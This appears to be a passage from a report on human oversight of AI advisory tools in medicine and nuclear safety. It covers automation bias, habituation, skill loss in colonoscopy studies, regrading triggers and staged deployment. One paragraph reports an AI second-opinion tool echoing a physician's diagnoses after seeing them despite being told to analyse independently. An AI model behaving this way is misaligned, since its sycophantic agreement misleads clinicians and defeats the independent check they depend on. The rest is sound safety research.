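A second person who works from separate evidence offers the strongest protection, because they can catch an error regardless of why the first person missed it. In nine of the Swedish cases, the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist to read the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the software every time. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true catch rate could still be as low as 72 per cent. The doctors also chose which ECGs to send, presumably those they already doubted, so a cardiologist who checked every ECG might do less well.

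Adding a second person does not help much if both people look at the same screen. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulator were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events the automation did not announce. Each member may assume the other has checked, and both start from the same mistaken message.

An AI model that gives a second opinion can also be influenced by the first. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the physician's three initial ones in a sample of cases. The AI's list included all three in 3 per cent of cases when it worked first, and in 48 per cent when it had already seen the physician's answer, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. If a physician pastes their own diagnosis into a chatbot and it agrees, that agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

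The earlier example of 1,000 decisions shows how much an independent review helps. The second tool let through 28 errors. A colleague who reviews each case without seeing the tool's advice, and who misses 20 per cent of the errors whatever their type, would reduce that to 5.6. A colleague who sees the advice and misses 70 per cent, as the first user did, would reduce it only to 19.6. The reduction would be even smaller if both people tend to miss the same errors.

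Independent verification can justify a lower risk level if the second person has evidence from outside the tool, has enough time, and has not seen the first answer. To catch omissions, they have to redo the task rather than read through the result, which can double the work. Siddique's analysis supports this arrangement for safety engineering, with the engineers and the AI analysing the hazards separately and a lead engineer then combining the results. Most organisations can do this only for the decisions with the highest consequence grades. A nuclear plant could have a second engineer plan the maintenance of its safety systems without seeing the AI's list, and accept a single review for the turbine.

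## How stakes rise as reliance grows over time

Most experiments on over-reliance last a few hours, but a hospital or power plant may use the same tool for years. Over those years, people's habits and the arrangements around the tool can change so much that the original severity grade becomes too low, even if the software hasn't changed.

If users check less, or lose the skill to check, more errors get through, which raises the risk level but not the consequence grade. The consequence grade rises if an organisation removes a defence that the original analysis relied on, or starts using the tool for more serious decisions.

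### Habituation to a reliable tool

People check less when checking rarely finds anything. Suppose an engineer reviews four AI findings a week, and the AI is right 99.5 per cent of the time. She will encounter about one error a year, and every other check will take time and only confirm the AI's finding. If the AI were right only 90 per cent of the time, she would encounter an error every two or three weeks and have a reason to keep checking.

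Habituation is hard to notice because error logs include only the errors that people find. If engineers report half as many errors as last year, the tool may have improved or the engineers may have stopped looking, and the log would be the same in either case.

### Slow decisions in nuclear safety review

People can gradually check less even when they have plenty of time. A nuclear regulator's staff may spend months on one technical review and years on a licence. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers what happens when AI summarises an applicant's documents for these staff, checks the documents against requirements and flags anomalies.

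Slow review gives people time to decide, lets several layers of staff catch errors, and requires reviewers to give written reasons that others can challenge. Stein argues that these advantages can wear away. The documents are so long and technical that reviewers are tempted to accept the AI's check for completeness, and they may start to treat the lack of a warning from the AI as evidence that there is no problem. Written reasons are also no safeguard if the reviewer has copied them from the AI. The quality of human checking at launch may therefore be a poor guide to its quality two years later.

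Most of the evidence for this comes from other fields:

| Stein's claim | Evidence he cites |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check less after months of reliable output | General reviews of automation research, most of it on much faster decisions |
| Staff lose skills that they stop practising | A general review of automation research |
| A team may miss what the AI misses | Experiments by Skitka and colleagues on simulated tasks |
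| Experts follow wrong advice | Trials with doctors, flight simulations and the Patriot shootings |
| Extra time helps, but only if reviewers still reason independently | Experiments on risky choices with and without time pressure |

Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited, because regulators do not yet use such tools on a large scale. He cites no study that followed safety reviewers through months of AI use. His argument is plausible, since a long deadline does not make it more rewarding to check and find nothing, but nobody has measured how quickly reviewers' checking declines in this work.

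Stein also points out that regulators already have nuclear human-factors guidance for assessing automation at the plants they oversee, and he wants them to apply the same discipline to their own reviews.

### Responsibility spread across a team

Several layers of review give much less protection if each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked. Suppose three reviewers each miss 40 per cent of the AI's errors, independently of one another. About 6 per cent of the errors (0.4³) get past all three. If each reviewer relies on the other two and now misses 80 per cent, about 51 per cent (0.8³) get through, eight times as many as before.

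Stein recommends that one named person should be responsible for each AI finding the organisation accepts, and that the sign-off should record who exercised independent judgement and on what basis. He also warns that formal rules will not be enough if managers penalise staff who disagree with the AI and delay the schedule.

Managers can also weaken the check by shortening schedules. Siddique describes a ratchet in which they see AI draft a safety analysis in minutes and cut the time allowed for the whole job. The engineers then have less time to look for missing hazards and rely more on the draft. Siddique argues this from theory, without new data, but a shorter schedule is easy to detect, so an organisation can treat it as a reason to reassess the tool.

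### Loss of unaided skill

A user who can no longer do the task alone will struggle to check the tool's advice or take over when it fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. This let the researchers compare procedures without AI in the three months before it arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors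 were getting used to it.

| Period | AI | Procedures | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen.

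However, the doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI than before it arrived. Either their own detection had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The second explanation is credible because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. That freed places for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study nearly doubled. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of patients were examined or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection fell most at two centres where it had been unusually high at first, which could partly be a return to normal.

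*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises further objections, including that the number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Advanced adenomas matter most for severity because they are the most likely to become cancer. But the main comparison included only about 90 of them, and the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of nearly half.

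Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
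|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden some loss.

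Taishi Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one centre in Japan and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. They report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. The study involved 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), so growing experience could have offset a decline here too.

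Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because they measured performance after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore be a lapse of attention that wears off once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that plans to give up its AI, but it would be less reassuring to one worried about outages, when staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors on an AI-free day. On present evidence, a loss of skill within months is possible in colonoscopy but unproven.

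Skills may fade more the longer people rely on a system. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. When their firm took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

New staff may never learn the skill. Lenharo also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about it afterwards, and those without scored 67 per cent. One programming session is weak evidence about skills developed over years in a control room, but it suggests that an organisation should test recent recruits separately. If it tests only long-serving staff, it may find that their skills have held up and miss that nobody is ready to replace them.

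### Lost backups and more serious cases

An organisation can lose its backup without anyone deciding to remove it. An experienced clerk retires, the licence for the old software lapses, or a paper index goes out of date. Each loss seems harmless because hardly anyone was using the backup. Stein notes that working without AI depends on keeping the underlying data, the older analysis tools and the manual procedures, as well as people who know how to use them.

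Use can also drift towards harder cases. A doctor who trusts the invented antibiotic tool with ordinary infections may consult it about a transplant patient, although nobody tested it on such patients. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked people's use of AI for general problem-solving over three rounds of questions. The share who used it for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent, and by the third round 74 per cent consulted it about difficult problems. Because the study did not focus on safety-critical work, it shows only that this kind of drift happens, not how common it is in such work.

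A grade applies to a specific use, so an organisation that moves a tool to a new setting cannot reuse the old grade. Siddique rates the severity of an unexpected robot arm movement as low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of a person with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

### When to regrade and what to measure

Some changes should prompt a new assessment as soon as they happen:

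| Trigger | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Junior doctors start using a tool designed for specialists | The share of errors that users catch |
| New cases | Doctors use the tool for transplant patients | The worst credible outcome |
| Removed backup | A plant closes its paper index | The defences that the grade relies on |
| Less time | Managers cut a review from five days to two | The share of errors that users catch |
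| Model update | The supplier replaces the language model | The kinds of error, how often they occur, and whether users recognise them |

The last row includes the users because they may have learned where the old model tended to go wrong. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for testing language models in nuclear work. Under this framework, a minor update to an established model may need only limited tests. After deployment, it includes automatic retesting, comparison with past performance, and periodic audits of how people use the system. The audits matter most for drift in use, because a model can pass every automatic test while staff rely on it for work that nobody assessed.

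Habituation and skill loss have no start date, so an organisation also needs a regular review, perhaps once a year for a moderate-grade tool and every three months for a high-grade one. Four measures are useful, shown here with invented results:

| Measure | At launch | Two years later | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that users accept | 90% | 98% | The tool has improved |
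| Documented disagreements per 1,000 recommendations | 40 | 5 | The tool has improved |
| Deliberately inserted errors that users catch | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | The new errors were harder to spot |
| Correct decisions with the tool switched off | 85% | 77% | The cases have become harder |

Stein recommends the first three, along with a check on whether the documented disagreements have any substance. Acceptance and disagreement are easy to track but ambiguous, so a change in either is mainly a reason to run the other tests. Inserting errors in simulated or past cases directly measures whether users still catch mistakes. The errors need to be similarly difficult each time, and there need to be enough of them. If users caught 16 of 20 at launch and 12 of 20 later, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall from 80 to 60 out of 100 almost certainly is not.

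A test of performance with the tool switched off needs a comparison group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill at time *t*, λₜ, as how well people decide without the tool after using it repeatedly, minus how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A negative value means they have lost skill. Suppose accuracy with the tool off falls by 8 percentage points, from 85 to 77 per cent, while accuracy among similar staff who never had the tool falls by 5 points, from 84 to 79. The cases have probably become harder for everyone, and the estimated effect of the tool is −8 − (−5) = −3 points. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would have put the tool's effect at −8 points.

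If the measures get worse, the organisation should recalculate how many errors get through and decide whether the tool still qualifies for its current level of oversight. It may be able to restore some of the lost checking. Stein proposes regular exercises in which staff review documents without AI. Doctors could similarly do some of their routine work with the AI switched off.

### A search tool that becomes the only route to a record

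Boring and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory researchers have adapted a small language model called MIRACLE to find and summarise documents in the US nuclear regulator's public archive. A power plant might use a similar tool to search its own maintenance records. The rest of this example is invented.

At launch, engineers use the tool for background reading. If it misses a document, they can look in the plant's index or ask one of two records clerks. The worst credible outcome is some wasted time, so the plant gives the tool a low severity grade.

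Over the next two years, the search tool's software stays the same, but the clerks retire and the plant stops updating the index. Engineers begin to use the tool when they plan work on the emergency cooling pumps. One pump has a non-standard bearing that needs an inspection every six months, and the only mention of this is in an old repair record.

The removed backup and the new use are both triggers, so an analyst traces the failure again. The tool does not return the repair record, the engineer leaves out the inspection, and the bearing wears until the pump fails when the plant needs it. The second pump can cool the reactor by itself. It has a standard bearing, and staff maintain it on a fixed timetable that does not depend on the search tool. Nobody is hurt, but the plant has lost part of its safety margin without its staff knowing. That justifies a moderate grade, one level higher than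 before. The analyst should also check whether any single record covers both pumps, because missing that record could disable both and would justify a high grade.

The plant then runs an exercise in which it hides 40 known records from the search results. In the same exercise at launch, engineers noticed 30 of the gaps because they compared the results with the index, but now they notice four. Warning them to be more careful would do little good, since they no longer have anything to compare the results with.

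The plant can accept the moderate grade and produce the extra evidence it requires, or it can restore a second way to find the records. An ordinary keyword search of the same archive would be inexpensive, and independent as long as it did not use the AI tool's index. The grade could return to low if engineers used the keyword search routinely and a repeat of the exercise showed that the search revealed the missing records.

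### When growing reliance is acceptable

Relying on a reliable tool can be sensible. Suppose an AI tool files routine reports and puts one in 1,000 in the wrong folder. If each report takes two minutes to check, staff would spend about 33 hours to find one misplaced report, and they could almost certainly use that time better. If the error were a fatal dose, the 33 hours would be well spent.

Losing a skill can be acceptable too. In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend more to other parts. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might inspect the bowel's blind spots more thoroughly. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or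 wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

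Whether a loss of skill is worth accepting depends on how good the tool is and how often people have to work without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before AI is introduced. Afterwards they find them in 34 per cent with the AI but only 22 per cent without it. Patients as a whole are better off if the AI is available more than half the time. In the Polish study, however, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients. If these patients were comparable to those seen before the AI was introduced, patients would have been worse off than before even if the AI had always been available.

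The case for accepting skill loss is strongest where the tool's benefit is proven, failures are obvious, and a fallback exists that does not need the old skill. It is weak where the user is supposed to catch the tool's errors, because that takes much the same skill as doing the task. It is also weak where an outage could affect many sites at once. Chehade's surgeons eventually had a better fallback, but patients who needed open surgery in the meantime still depended on a surgeon who knew how to perform it.

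## Why deployment starts in low-consequence settings

When an organisation introduces an advisory tool, it does not yet know how often the tool will fail in daily use, or how many of the failures its staff will catch. The usual answer is staged deployment, which begins with work where a failure costs little. The argument for starting there has four steps:

1. Nobody knows a new system's failure rate in advance.
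2. Only use under real conditions reveals it.
3. Use exposes people to the failures.
4. The first uses should therefore be ones where a failure is cheap and reversible.

A failure is reversible only if someone notices it in time. A tool that drafts meeting minutes is a good choice for the first stage of deployment if the people who attended will read the minutes, but a poor one if the minutes go straight into an archive, because nobody will find the mistakes or learn from them.

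An organisation could also limit harm by using the tool only a few times in high-consequence work, but it would learn less about the tool. Halving the number of uses halves both the expected harm and the amount of evidence, whereas moving the same uses to lower-consequence work reduces the expected harm without reducing the amount of evidence.

Every passenger flight is high-consequence, so aviation has to limit the number of aircraft in early service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests can give enough confidence to operate a small fleet for, say, the first six months, but they cannot show that the aircraft type will be safe for its whole life. A clean record over those months then supports operating more aircraft for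 the next six.

### What a clean record shows

The formula given earlier for clean tests also applies to live use. After *n* independent uses without a failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication.

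| Clean uses | Failure rate they still allow | Chance that a tool that fails once in 500 uses gets this far without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 500 will fail about six times in 3,000 uses. The organisation learns the same failure rate whether the tool drafts documents or recommends drug doses, but someone can redo six failed documents, while six wrong doses may injure six patients if nobody catches the errors.

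The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, the failure rate could still be 0.2 per cent after 3,000 uses without a reported failure.

The evidence is still useful after one failure. The limit is then about 4.7/*n*, so the organisation would need about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. But a developer should not restart the count after each failure. A tool that fails on average once in 500 uses has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 uses without a failure, so a developer who keeps restarting will soon have a clean run to report.

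In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) explain why a developer's claim gives little protection at first, even if it rests on design work and puts the failure rate far below what any trial could demonstrate. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion uses, and believe that it fails at most once in 1,000 if they are wrong. The risk on the next use could then be as high as 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent chance that the assessors are wrong, so strengthening the claim to one failure in a trillion uses would make almost no difference.

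Failure-free use reduces this risk slowly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, assessors are 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. They need 1,000 failure-free uses before they can justify even the claim that the next use has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Starting with low-consequence work reduces the possible harm from the first day, whether or not the assessors are right.

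### The stages and what opens the next one

Most plans for staged deployment follow a similar order. The criteria in this table are examples. Before each stage begins, an organisation should set its own criteria based on the harm that a failure could do at the next stage.

| Stage | What the organisation learns | Example of a criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | Whether the tool can do the task at all | It meets its accuracy target on records from another site and a later period |
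| Silent running | How often the tool is wrong on live cases | No dangerous error in 3,000 cases, and no group of patients for whom it does clearly worse |
| Advice in low-consequence work | What people do with the advice | Users catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors |
| Advice in higher-consequence work | Whether results improve, and whether users still catch errors under pressure | Better results than current practice in a controlled comparison |
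| More autonomy | Whether the safeguards work when nobody approves each action | None, but the organisation returns to an earlier stage if performance falls |

Tests on past cases are cheap and expose nobody to harm, but the IAEA warns that good results may not carry over to rare events missing from the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. In it, developers test the model on data from other places and times, then lock it so that the version they run silently is the one they intend to use.

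Silent running, which medical researchers also call a silent trial or shadow mode, can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. The model scored 0.90 in development but only 0.50 on live patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The live patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and their images came in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

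Accuracy is only part of what to measure. The heart-rhythm proposal also covers late predictions, missing data and how often the model is run on a kind of patient it was not built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) requires stress tests before the tool leaves this stage, for example on scans badly distorted by a metal implant. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports, however, that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance, so a hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" should ask how many cases the trial covered and what would have counted as failing.

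Silent running reveals the tool's errors under real conditions without exposing anyone to them, so the second and third steps of the argument for starting in low-consequence settings then apply only to users' errors. Nobody can find out whether doctors will follow bad advice, or stop looking for what the tool omits, until doctors see the advice. The main purpose of the low-consequence stage is therefore to test how people and the tool work together.

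AI advice in higher-consequence work needs to be compared with current practice, because at that stage the organisation is asking patients or the public to bear a real risk in return for a benefit. Deployment may never reach the last stage. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that deployment may be more flexible where a person makes the decision and a failure would have minor consequences, but that in the most extreme cases the consequences may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

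### Two nuclear versions of the ladder

The IAEA describes a strategy for introducing systems that a plant ultimately wants to run autonomously. At first, the system only makes recommendations to an operator, while the plant runs in the traditional way. As the plant gains experience, it gives the system more responsibility under human oversight, and then autonomy if the system performs well. The IAEA advises plants to document this strategy and specify how they will judge performance at each level of oversight.

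During the first of these steps, the AI tool runs alongside the existing method, which remains the official one. The IAEA calls this parallel deployment. It lets staff get used to the tool, and a disagreement between the two methods may expose a weakness in the old one. The need to run in parallel can restrict the AI's design, but the IAEA considers that the benefits can justify this.

The IAEA also states that AI failures during parallel deployment would have no consequences, but this is true only if the plant hides the AI's output from operators. Operators who see it may rely on it too much, even though the official procedure has not changed.

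A high acceptance rate is a poor criterion for moving to higher-consequence settings. As the IAEA points out, a person who accepts every recommendation is not acting as a backstop.

In the UK, the 2023 sandbox pilot by ONR and the Environment Agency recommended phased deployment wherever an AI failure could affect safety, security or the environment. One of its two test cases was a system that helps a plant decide which components to inspect for defects. Participants discussed using the system first as an adviser and then as a supervisor, and gaining experience with it on equipment that has no safety significance.

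A mistake can do more harm when the system acts as a supervisor than when it acts as an adviser. As an adviser, it recommends components to inspect. If it wrongly recommends one, inspectors waste some time, and if it overlooks one, the normal inspection plan should still cover it. As a supervisor, it can decide that a component needs no inspection, so a mistake may leave a defect in place until the component fails.

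ONR lists the system's authority, the safety significance of its work and whether it keeps learning during use as separate sources of uncertainty. It makes sense to change only one at a time. If a plant gave the inspection system more authority and moved it to safety equipment in the same month, and mistakes then increased, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

The follow-up project also aimed to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and safety significance to more demanding ones. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) advises operators to start with strict controls if they are unsure how reliable an AI component is, and to relax those controls where experience shows they are more burdensome than necessary. Operators may need to plan for this when designing the facility, because controls built into the structure are hard to remove later.

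One proposed use in that project is an AI system that would read radiographs of welds. Its target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 per cent of the defects that matter, at 95 per cent confidence. A test on 29 such defects with no misses would meet this standard, because a system that detected only 90 per cent would pass less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹). But a system that passed could still miss nearly one defect in ten. That may be acceptable where other checks follow, but not where the AI is the last check.

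### How quickly to expand

A clean record justifies a limited amount of further use, and a growing organisation can use up that amount quickly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this amount for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. If assessors are 92 per cent sure beforehand that a system has no dangerous design fault, then after any amount of use without a mishap, they can be about 95 per cent confident that five times as much further use will also be free of mishaps.

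With a fixed number of vehicles, two clean months therefore support the next ten. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, use accumulates faster, so a clean year supports only about another year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. Suppose a hospital uses a tool for 1,000 patients over three months, and its owner then installs the tool in 20 similar hospitals. On the same assumptions, the 5,000 further uses that the record supports would take about three weeks.

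Hospitals can adopt this deployment pattern more safely than they can rely on the numbers. Bishop and colleagues consider a substantial chance of zero faults plausible for simple, well-verified systems, but not generally for complex ones that depend on machine learning. For complex systems, their simplest method works only as an approximation during a short early period. A single mishap also removes all the confidence built up in the system, and the method has no way to restore it.

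### Rare and severe cases

Critics of starting in low-consequence settings can object that easy cases reveal little about rare, severe ones. Suppose the invented antibiotic tool is always right about ordinary infections but misses half of all sepsis cases. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has sepsis, it will miss an average of 1.5 cases among 3,000 patients, a failure rate of 0.05 per cent, and there is a 22 per cent chance that it will miss none. On a ward where one patient in 20 has sepsis, the same tool would fail 2.5 per cent of patients.

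The clinic's figure holds only for its own mix of patients. The objection is therefore a good reason not to move a tool to higher-consequence work on its low-consequence record alone. Starting in low-consequence settings is still useful because it can expose a confusing display or users who never read the evidence.

Simulation can supply the severe cases. If the hospital tests the tool on ten realistic cases of sepsis, the chance that it gets all of them right is about one in 1,000. The IAEA similarly recommends testing AI systems on extreme cases and holding drills in which staff practise responding to a failure. However, simulation covers only the situations its designers thought of.

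Some systems can first be run silently in the high-consequence setting itself. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a system that UK hospital staff first ran this way. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, but the AI's mistakes could not affect a patient because radiologists and clinicians did not see its output. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

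When accidents are too rare to measure directly, Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, suggest tracking near misses. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so by finding and correcting their causes, a developer can gain confidence faster than losses occur. If doctors catch nine out of ten dangerous recommendations, for example, there will be nine near misses for every uncaught error. Tracking near misses works best for errors of commission, because unnoticed omissions leave no record. Koopman and Wagner also insist that a developer expect the system to be safe enough before the first pilot, rather than wait for fatal crashes to show otherwise.

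### Trust that carries over

Starting in low-consequence settings could make the later stages more dangerous. A tool moves to higher-consequence work only if it has seldom failed, so by then its users have had months of good advice and may already have developed the habituation described earlier. For example, a nurse who has learned to accept the check-up dates it suggests may accept its drug doses just as readily.

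Users form habits wherever they start using a tool, and those who start with high-consequence work form them where mistakes injure people. In low-consequence work, they can see the tool fail and learn which kinds of advice to doubt. But when the tool rarely fails there, they will learn this only if the organisation plants errors and then shows them which ones they missed.

The organisation should also measure the catch rate again for the new task. Suppose nurses catch 90 of 100 planted errors in check-up dates but only 60 of 100 in simulated drug doses. The result for dates is no evidence that nurses will catch enough dosing errors, so the hospital should keep the dosing advice hidden until it has improved the check. Participants in the UK pilot wanted users to begin in "a spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI's output. They also foresaw that operators might eventually have to justify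 overruling the AI, which would encourage them to accept its output. An organisation can reduce that pressure by asking for a reason when someone accepts high-consequence advice as well as when they reject it.

These measures only partly answer the objection, because nothing can restore the caution that experienced users had on the first day. A reviewer should therefore not assume that users will catch the same share of errors at a later stage as they did at an early one.

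### When the setting changes

Experience in one setting may count for little in another, even when the second looks easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. In their example, assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones.

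More winter driving soon stops adding much confidence in the car's summer safety. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter scenarios, the assessors can be 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this only to about 89.9 per cent. The method deliberately assumes the worst case consistent with the assessors' stated beliefs, so someone who could justify more detailed beliefs might claim higher confidence.

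A move to higher-consequence work is usually less favourable than a move from winter to summer, because the cases are often harder as well as more serious. Nobody could be 90 per cent confident that patients in intensive care are no harder to advise on than patients at a routine clinic, so the clinic's record might not count at all towards the estimate of the failure rate in intensive care. The UK pilot similarly advised operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate for a new use unless they can show otherwise.

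Operators moving an AI system to a new setting need to collect new evidence there, starting with silent running, and can use their earlier experience where it transfers. ONR expects operators to revalidate the system for each new application, but notes that general lessons from the first can speed up the second. A hospital that has already connected a tool to its records, trained its staff and learned to monitor errors can build on that work. ONR adds that less of this learning may transfer if decisions in the new use depend more heavily on the AI.

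### Delay where the need is greatest

The remaining objection is that staged deployment withholds a tool from the people who could gain most. An earlier warning of sepsis can save a life, while a better-timed check-up rarely does, so a hospital that starts by using the tool to schedule check-ups delays the larger benefit.

Much of this delay is avoidable because some stages can overlap. A hospital can run the sepsis warnings silently on its wards while clinic staff use the tool's advice on check-ups. The length of silent running also depends on how quickly cases accumulate. A hospital with ten suitable patients a day needs 300 days to collect 3,000 cases, but 20 similar hospitals that pool their results need only 15. Harm that develops slowly would still take longer than that to appear.

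An AI tool can also provide some of its benefit before anyone relies on it. According to the American Nuclear Society, participants in the OECD project on real-time monitoring suggested that, for high-stakes decisions, AI could supplement conventional methods with a secondary analysis, or a rule-based or physics model could corroborate the AI's output. Engineers who complete their own analysis before looking at the AI's may catch something they missed, and they still have their own answer if the AI is wrong.

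The objection is strongest where current practice is dangerous. The IAEA advises weighing the risk of an AI system against the risk of current or alternative solutions, and the glove-box robot shows that this comparison can favour a system whose failure would be serious. Suppose a remote clinic has no doctor at night, and a nurse has to decide which patients to send on a four-hour journey to hospital. Using the tool only to schedule check-ups for the first year would do little for these patients.

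Such a clinic could reasonably start with the serious decision, after testing the tool on past cases and running it for a period without showing its output to the nurse. The tool could then recommend a journey that the nurse had not planned, but not advise against one that she had. Its wrong recommendations would mostly lead to wasted trips. The nurse might still be reassured when the tool recommends nothing, so she should make her own decision before she sees its output.

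## What staged deployments have done and found

The most detailed public records of staged deployment come from medicine. A language model in Kenyan clinics and an AI system in Swedish breast screening have both gone from early checks to large randomised trials. Nuclear organisations have started with simpler tasks, such as searching documents, and have published much less about the results.

### Penda Health's first version

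Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the clinical officer's notes and comments on them. Even in ordinary outpatient care, the worst credible outcome of bad advice is death, because some of the patients are infants with dangerous infections. Penda limited the tool's influence by leaving every decision to the clinician. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so it did not grade the tool.

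*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's earlier decision-support tools. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built rule-based reminders into its medical records. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year, but the reminders covered only a few conditions. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which gave advice when a clinician clicked a button.

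Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases, scoring the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to judge. The other 99 scored 3 or more, and the team found none unsafe. The audit gave Penda's leaders the confidence to develop the tool further.

A larger review was less reassuring. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 uses of the first version from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent), including 37 with major safety concerns.

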